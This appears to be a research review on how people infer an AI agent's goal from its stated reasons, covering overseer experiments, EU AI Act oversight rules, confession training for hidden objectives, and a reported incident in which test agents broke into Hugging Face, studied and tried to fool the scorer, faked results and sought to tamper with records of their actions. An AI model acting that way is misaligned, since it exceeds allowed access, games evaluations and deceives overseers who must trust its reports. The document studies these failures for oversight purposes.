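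The overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the assistant claimed. But when the excerpts didn't name the restaurants they described, detailed accounts made the overseers reject many more good recommendations, 60% on average compared with 39% when there was no account. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad stayed about the same, so the detailed accounts had mainly made them more suspicious. The researchers calculated that if half of the recommendations were bad, a detailed account would be worth having only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

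When overseers wrongly rejected a good recommendation in this condition, about 60% of the reasons they gave were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Naming the restaurant in each excerpt eliminated that complaint and greatly reduced wrong rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. The confidence reported by the worst of them, a Qwen model, didn't help identify its mistakes, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

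These overseers may have become more suspicious rather than more trusting because their instructions said that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims. It may also have mattered that they always had the evidence of a mistake in front of them. If an agent favours airline A, its overseer may have nothing comparable to check, and the researchers say that hidden errors remain an open question. The effect also varied by model, and two Claude models barely changed. No people reviewed these recommendations, so we don't know whether people would have responded the same way.

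### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

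High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so a system that screens job applicants would normally fall under these rules. A flight-booking agent probably wouldn't. The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

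Article 14 doesn't explicitly ask overseers to know a system's goal, but they may need to know it to recognise an anomaly. For example, a booking with airline A only looks odd to an overseer who knows the agent should have chosen the cheaper flight. A provider might offer rationales to help overseers understand the system, but overseers saying they feel they understand it would, on its own, be poor evidence that they can do what the article asks. Overseers who know they might rely too much on a system may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

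### Inferring a motive from records

Sometimes people have to work out what agents were pursuing after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for risks, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagreed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents.

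What OpenAI should do depends on the agents' goal. Keeping the solutions somewhere safer might solve the problem if the agents were only looking for solutions, but not if they were looking for ways to fool the scorer.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces. To study motives, they had other AI agents classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour. The scorer came up in 97 of them. But 89 showed an interest in solutions or in other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or in passwords and other credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, so these counts alone hardly favour one explanation over the other.

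The agents' actions are more informative. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. Yet, as Cotra told a reporter for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they kept coordinating and turned their attention to the scoring system. An agent that wanted only the answers would not have needed to continue.

It still isn't clear what goal led the agents to study the scorer. They believed, wrongly, that it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating, so looking for answers and studying the scorer could both have been ways of passing the test. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own result. However, some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One wrote in its trace, "Our own utility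 maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some agents may also have been following instructions. A quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and a researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations.

Wijk and colleagues described the reasons as "apparent" and warned that they hadn't had time to check the classifications in detail. They had less confidence in their conclusions than they would for a simpler incident, because the transcripts were so long that AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had to do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they found no specific case of this.

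They did find that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. People who read such an analysis could become overconfident without seeing the original trace, because the model's fluent report includes the agent's own fluent account of its reasons.

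The records weren't entirely reliable either. At least 96 transcripts contained results that the agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the main model, and their investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their conclusion is therefore about why the agents acted as they did in one incident, which is narrower than a claim about the agents' goal.

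### What overseers would lose without rationales

The Hugging Face incident is also a good argument for keeping rationales, because many agents wrote openly about aims their overseers would have objected to. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. In his summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The tampering was mostly meant to fool the scorer. Without the traces, it would have been much harder to find out whom the agents were trying to fool.

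Some overseers would benefit less. The investigators had raw traces, while most users of commercial agents see only summaries. The agents also seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they mention one possible reason, which is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning traces. Agents that were penalised in training for what they wrote in their reasoning might be less open.

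Rationales also save attention, which overseers may badly need. In the example of 1,000 runs, they spared the overseer 95 needless queries, or almost eight hours of work if each took five minutes. She could save the same time by asking fewer questions, but a real overseer with too much to check might start approving runs without looking at them. A short reason could at least help her notice a run that has obviously gone wrong.

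Even if missed runs were all that mattered, the rationales would be worth having if more than about a third of the bad agents openly stated the wrong goal. This estimate assumes that the overseer always notices when they do, and that she still questions 40% of the other bad runs. If 17 of the 50 bad agents are open about their goal, she catches those 17 and about 13 of the other 33. That total of 30 is as many as she caught without rationales, and she still makes only half as many needless queries.

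Nobody knows what that share is for agents with hidden goals, and the hint tests by Chua and Evans suggest it could vary a lot with the model and the kind of influence.

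## What brings people's confidence about an agent's goal closer to the truth?

People's confidence about an agent's goal can become more accurate because they learn more about the goal, or because they become less sure about a goal they never knew. A less confident overseer may check a booking she would otherwise have approved, but she still won't know what the agent is pursuing. So it matters whether a remedy improved people's scores on a test with a right answer or only changed their ratings.

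Most research on correcting people's confidence in AI systems is about overreliance, which usually means accepting a system's wrong output. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, remedies for overreliance fall mainly into two groups. Some get people to weigh the evidence, for example by giving them arguments for and against an answer. Others explain the system so that people can judge how reliable it is. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds on people's judgments of answers, not of agents' goals.

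### Predicting before reading

Before reading the agent's reason, the traveller could look at the available flights and write down which one she expects the agent to book. Almost any decent flight looks sensible after she reads a sentence about its price and layover. But if she wrote down a cheap flight on airline B and the agent books airline A, she has to explain why her prediction was wrong. This only helps when the two possible goals lead to different bookings. If airline A has the best flight that day, she will predict correctly and may become even surer of a mistaken view.

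In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and then read an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, although they had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. Answering first did make some people harder to sway. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, their odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI were about 42% lower.

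The explanation raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy, even though they had answered first. But these comparisons are between stages, so they can't show whether confidence would have risen even more if people hadn't answered first. The participants also gave their own answers and didn't try to predict the AI's.

Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted what GPT-4 would say before they read its explanation, and their confidence still rose far more than their accuracy. However, they guessed the same answer twice, so nothing had contradicted their first guess when they read the explanation. The traveller would see the actual booking before reading the explanation. None of the experiments described here tests that sequence with an agent's goal.

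A milder version is to ask people questions that make them reflect on the AI's advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) suggests that such questions lead people to examine the AI's reasoning more critically, but reports that users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. In the same paper, showing people how confident the AI was seemed more helpful in getting them to rely on it less when it was wrong. That wouldn't help much with goals, because an agent could be 95% confident that it had found a good flight and the traveller still wouldn't know whether the flight was good for her or for airline A.

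### Quizzing overseers

Before letting overseers widen an agent's permissions, a company could test whether they can predict its choices. For example, it could ask them which of three flights the agent would book, then run the agent to check their answers. As in any prediction test, the possible goals have to lead to different bookings. Asking overseers to name the agent's goal would be harder to score, because there may be nobody who knows the right answer for an agent already in use.

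The closest evidence comes from the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, where online participants clearly lowered their ratings of their own understanding only when they saw their test results. This suggests that people who take a quiz should see their scores. The feedback brought participants' ratings closer to the truth, but lower ratings aren't evidence that they had learned how the AI worked.

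Seeing one's mistakes doesn't always help, either. In the study by Baer and colleagues, many people with inaccurate explanations still felt they understood the AI after 20 practice rounds with feedback. Both experiments were about how an AI classifies cases, and neither tested whether overseers make better decisions after taking a quiz about an agent's goal.

### Labelling the text

Companies could also attach a warning to each trace or stated reason, such as "The system generated this text, which may not describe what caused its choice." This is accurate and might stop people from treating the text as a report of a motive. But the warning would appear on honest and misleading reasons alike, so at best it would make people trust all of them less.

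Whether that is an improvement depends on how common biased agents are. Suppose a label exactly undid the effect of the rationales in the earlier invented example, where they made the traveller more willing to accept both honest and biased agents. If half of the agents were biased, as in that example, she would judge slightly more agents correctly. If only 5% were biased, she would catch more of the biased agents but would now reject half of the honest ones, so her share of correct judgements would fall from about 81% to 51%.

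A more specific label might do better, such as one showing how often a model mentioned a planted influence in tests. Readers would then know how much weight to give it when the model doesn't mention an influence, provided the rates covered the kind of influence they were worried about. The studies described here don't test how either kind of label affects people's beliefs about an agent's goal.

### Showing cases where the goals diverge

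A more direct remedy is to show people what the agent does when its possible goals lead to different choices. Those choices are much stronger evidence of its goal than a reason it would give whichever goal it had. An operator or independent tester could take a real request, raise the price of airline A's flight by 200 dollars, and run the agent again. The traveller would then see both bookings side by side.

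A tester has to select these cases, because ordinary examples may not include any. If the interests of the traveller and airline A conflict in 10% of requests, a random sample of five bookings will include no conflict 59% of the time, and a sample of twenty will include none 12% of the time. But the tester can only choose cases that distinguish between goals she has thought of. If she varies only the fares and the airlines' names, she may never discover that the agent favours flights from a particular airport.

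Some evidence suggests that people learn more about an agent's goal from its behaviour than from prose. In the Ms. Pacman study, people identified goals far better from videos than from descriptions of the next action, although nobody had chosen the videos to separate the four goals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) mentions a 2019 paper by Sandy Huang and colleagues about robots that select behaviours to help people learn the robots' objectives. A language-model agent would need a similar test, in which some people see cases where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour and others see the same number of ordinary cases.

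### Explanations based on simulations

If a tester can rerun an agent, a language model can do some of the testing and write up the results. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that does this for simulated vehicles. If a user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes, the language model can have the simulator replay the scene with a vehicle added, removed or behaving differently. The model writes an explanation after each replay, for up to ten rounds, and then writes a final one. In one example, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when the simulator prevented vehicle 1 from merging, so the explanation was that vehicle 0 had changed lanes to avoid vehicle 1.

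The researchers compared these explanations, across ten traffic scenarios, with ones the same models wrote without the simulator. The evaluator, another language model (Claude 3.5), chose each vehicle's goal from four options and rated the explanations for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Goal identified, without simulator | Goal identified, with AXIS | Rating without simulator (1–5) | Rating with AXIS (1–5) |
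|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 2.86 | 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 2.69 | 3.49 |
| Llama 70B | 45% | 64% | 2.81 | 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 3.33 | 3.37 |

With no explanation, Claude identified the goal 56% of the time. The ordinary explanations therefore helped little or not at all, while the AXIS explanations from four of the five models did help. The 23% improvement given in the paper's summary is a relative figure. For GPT-4.1, it is a rise of 14 percentage points.

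Ratings did not reliably reflect this improvement. Claude rated explanations from GPT-4.1 and Llama lower when they were produced with AXIS, even though it identified more goals with them. Gyevnár and colleagues found that Claude often marked explanations down for omitting raw data such as exact timings, which people might not want.

The gains are uncertain. The published figures imply about 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement is roughly three more correct answers. The researchers also reported results for the best explanation from each set of rounds, which they chose partly by how well it matched an expert's account of the scene. Ordinary users wouldn't have that account, so they might get worse explanations.

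A language model made all the predictions, so we don't know whether people would learn as much from AXIS, and the researchers leave a human study to future work. The best human evidence for explanations grounded in an agent's actual choices is still the small study by Zhang and colleagues, in which students got better at predicting a rescue worker's next move. A "goal" in AXIS is a place that a vehicle is trying to reach, which soon becomes obvious to anyone who keeps watching, whereas a preference for airline A could stay hidden through many bookings.

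The method should still suit a booking agent, because the agent is software that its operator can rerun on altered search results. The traveller could try something similar by submitting slightly different requests, but she can't see the operator's instructions or control which flights appear.

### Robots that show what they have learned

People who teach robots have a similar problem, because they need to know what the robot has learned so far. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, proposed that a robot could show this through the questions it asks. Suppose a robot learning to put away dishes knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. It shows its teacher two possible movements and asks which one she prefers. If only one ends with the dishes properly stacked, she may think the robot is still confused about stacking. If both movements stack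 the dishes properly but carry them at different heights, she can see what the robot knows and what it doesn't.

The researchers assumed that people expect a robot's questions to match what it has learned:

$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert(\mu_Q,\sigma_Q)-z\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $Q$ is a question, and $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and spread of features such as height across the movements it shows. The robot's learning is $z$, which records the behaviour it would produce and how unsure it is about each feature. The robot then chooses the question that maximises

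$$I(\theta^*; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*).$$

The first term is how much the robot expects to learn about the person's true preferences $\theta^*$ from her answer $q$. In the second term, $b_H(z^*)$ is how strongly she should come to believe the truth about what the robot has learned, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that belief gets.

In an online test, 50 people watched a robot's questions and rated how well it had learned each of three preferences. On average, their ratings matched how well it had actually learned them. They rated the robot as less sure about height when it was unsure about it, and likewise for its distance from a ball. All of the questions were chosen to be revealing, so the test couldn't show whether they worked better than ordinary ones.

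In a study with ten people, researchers prevented a robot from ever learning which cup to pick up, then asked people what it had learned after it had asked twelve questions. When the robot had asked only the questions most useful for its own learning, people were unsure about everything, including what it had learned. When its questions were also meant to reveal what it had learned, people correctly recognised that it knew the shelf and the position but not the cup. The revealing questions improved people's measured understanding, but the study had very few participants and only three preferences to keep track of.

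A travel agent's questions could be informative in the same way. If the agent asks a traveller whether she would prefer the 9.40 or the 11.15 flight, and both are on airline A, she might notice that it has already settled on the airline. But Habibian's robot chose its questions to reveal what it had learned. An agent without that aim could include a token flight on airline B and still book airline A whatever she answered.

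Merker and colleagues had a robot say in words what it was unsure about. The robot looked for features that varied a lot across a person's demonstrations. For example, if someone always keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it at varying distances from a laptop, she may not care about the laptop, or she may not have been paying attention to it. The robot then says it is uncertain about distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

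Twelve people taught a real robot arm by giving new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned, and after it named the feature it was unsure about. On average, the robot's learning improved slightly when it named the feature and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. But the learning method gave extra weight to the named feature only in the naming condition. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences weren't significant. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the learning method information about what the teacher was attending to.

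The study asked people which features they had emphasised, but didn't directly test whether they understood the robot. After hearing the explanation, they overwhelmingly emphasised the right feature. After watching a single example of the robot's behaviour, they often emphasised the wrong one, so one example wasn't enough to identify the problem. Even so, five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The robot's statement was always correct, so we don't know how quickly people would have noticed a wrong one.

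A display can also show a robot's current goal while people control it. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a joystick to move a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. Some displays put a box around the object the robot was aiming for, or named it aloud. Others also gave the robot's confidence in the alternatives.

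The robot's guess matched the person's intention more of the time with each display than with none, and the robot changed its guess less often. Extra detail about alternatives had no further measurable benefit. Trust rose significantly only with the simple box display in the more cluttered of two tasks, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. People can therefore work better with a robot without reporting more trust in it.

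These results are about coordination. People rated how well the displays helped them understand the robot's plan, but no one tested their understanding. They probably steered better because they could see when the robot had guessed wrong, which would require some understanding of its current goal. But in the earlier study by Amitai and colleagues, showing people an agent's guesses about their destination didn't significantly improve performance, so the benefit may depend on the task.

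In all three robotics studies, what people saw came from the same estimates that guided the robot's behaviour, or from researchers who knew what the robot had yet to learn. A booking agent can write "I am aiming for the best flight for you" even if that statement has no connection to how it chooses flights.

### Training models to admit hidden objectives

If an agent's explanations can't be trusted, developers could try to make it more honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual mistakes, then tested whether it would also admit to a hidden objective.

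The training used 770 examples based on 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In half of the examples, the model learned to answer wrongly and to admit that its answer was false when the user asked whether it was true. In the other half, it learned to answer correctly and confirm that its answer was true. None of the examples involved a hidden objective.

In the test, the model carried out long tasks under instructions that gave it a secret objective and told it not to disclose that objective. In one task, which closely resembles the traveller's problem, the model had to book flights for visitors to a conference, with the secret objective of booking only American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive. In the other tasks, it had to share a user's location with an outsider, get a student's email address, or send the student a suspicious link.

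Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of admissions that were true:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The trained model scored 0.98 on average, and the original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden goal. The rate of false confessions was at most 1%. When asked for details, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, and the original revealed none, as judged by another language model. Giving the trained model an innocent cover story to use under questioning did not change this result in three of the four tasks.

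The generalisation from school questions to secret bookings is impressive, but it depended on how the researchers trained and questioned the model. When they trained it only to admit mistakes that someone else had placed in the conversation, it no longer revealed details. It also confessed more readily when they began with a multiple-choice question than when they just asked what its secret objective was. Questions about harm worked less well, partly because an overpriced flight isn't obviously harmful.

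The training also made the model worse at following a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, which it did 61% of the time, compared with 72% before. Li and colleagues think this change probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause. The trained model still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before, so an overseer would have to ask the right question and act on the answer.

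More importantly, every objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model was reporting what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. But training can also lead an agent to favour one airline without any written instruction. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to objectives acquired in training, and that a model might pursue one without being able to describe it. Such a model could honestly deny having an objective that it was in fact pursuing.

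As with an ordinary stated reason, the value of a denial depends on how often biased agents would have admitted their bias. If the traveller starts out 80% sure that her agent serves her, a denial should make her almost 99% sure if 95% of biased agents would have confessed, but only about 82% sure if 10% would have. These numbers are invented and assume that honest agents never confess. Even if agents usually confess to bias that comes from written instructions, they may confess at a different rate to goals they acquired in training.

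An independent check of an agent's goal has to use the agent's choices. A tester could offer the agent a much cheaper flight on another airline and see whether it still books American Airlines. The request should look ordinary because language models often know when someone is evaluating them, as Joe Needham and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper. An agent that admitted to favouring American would make the check easier, because the tester would know which fares to change.
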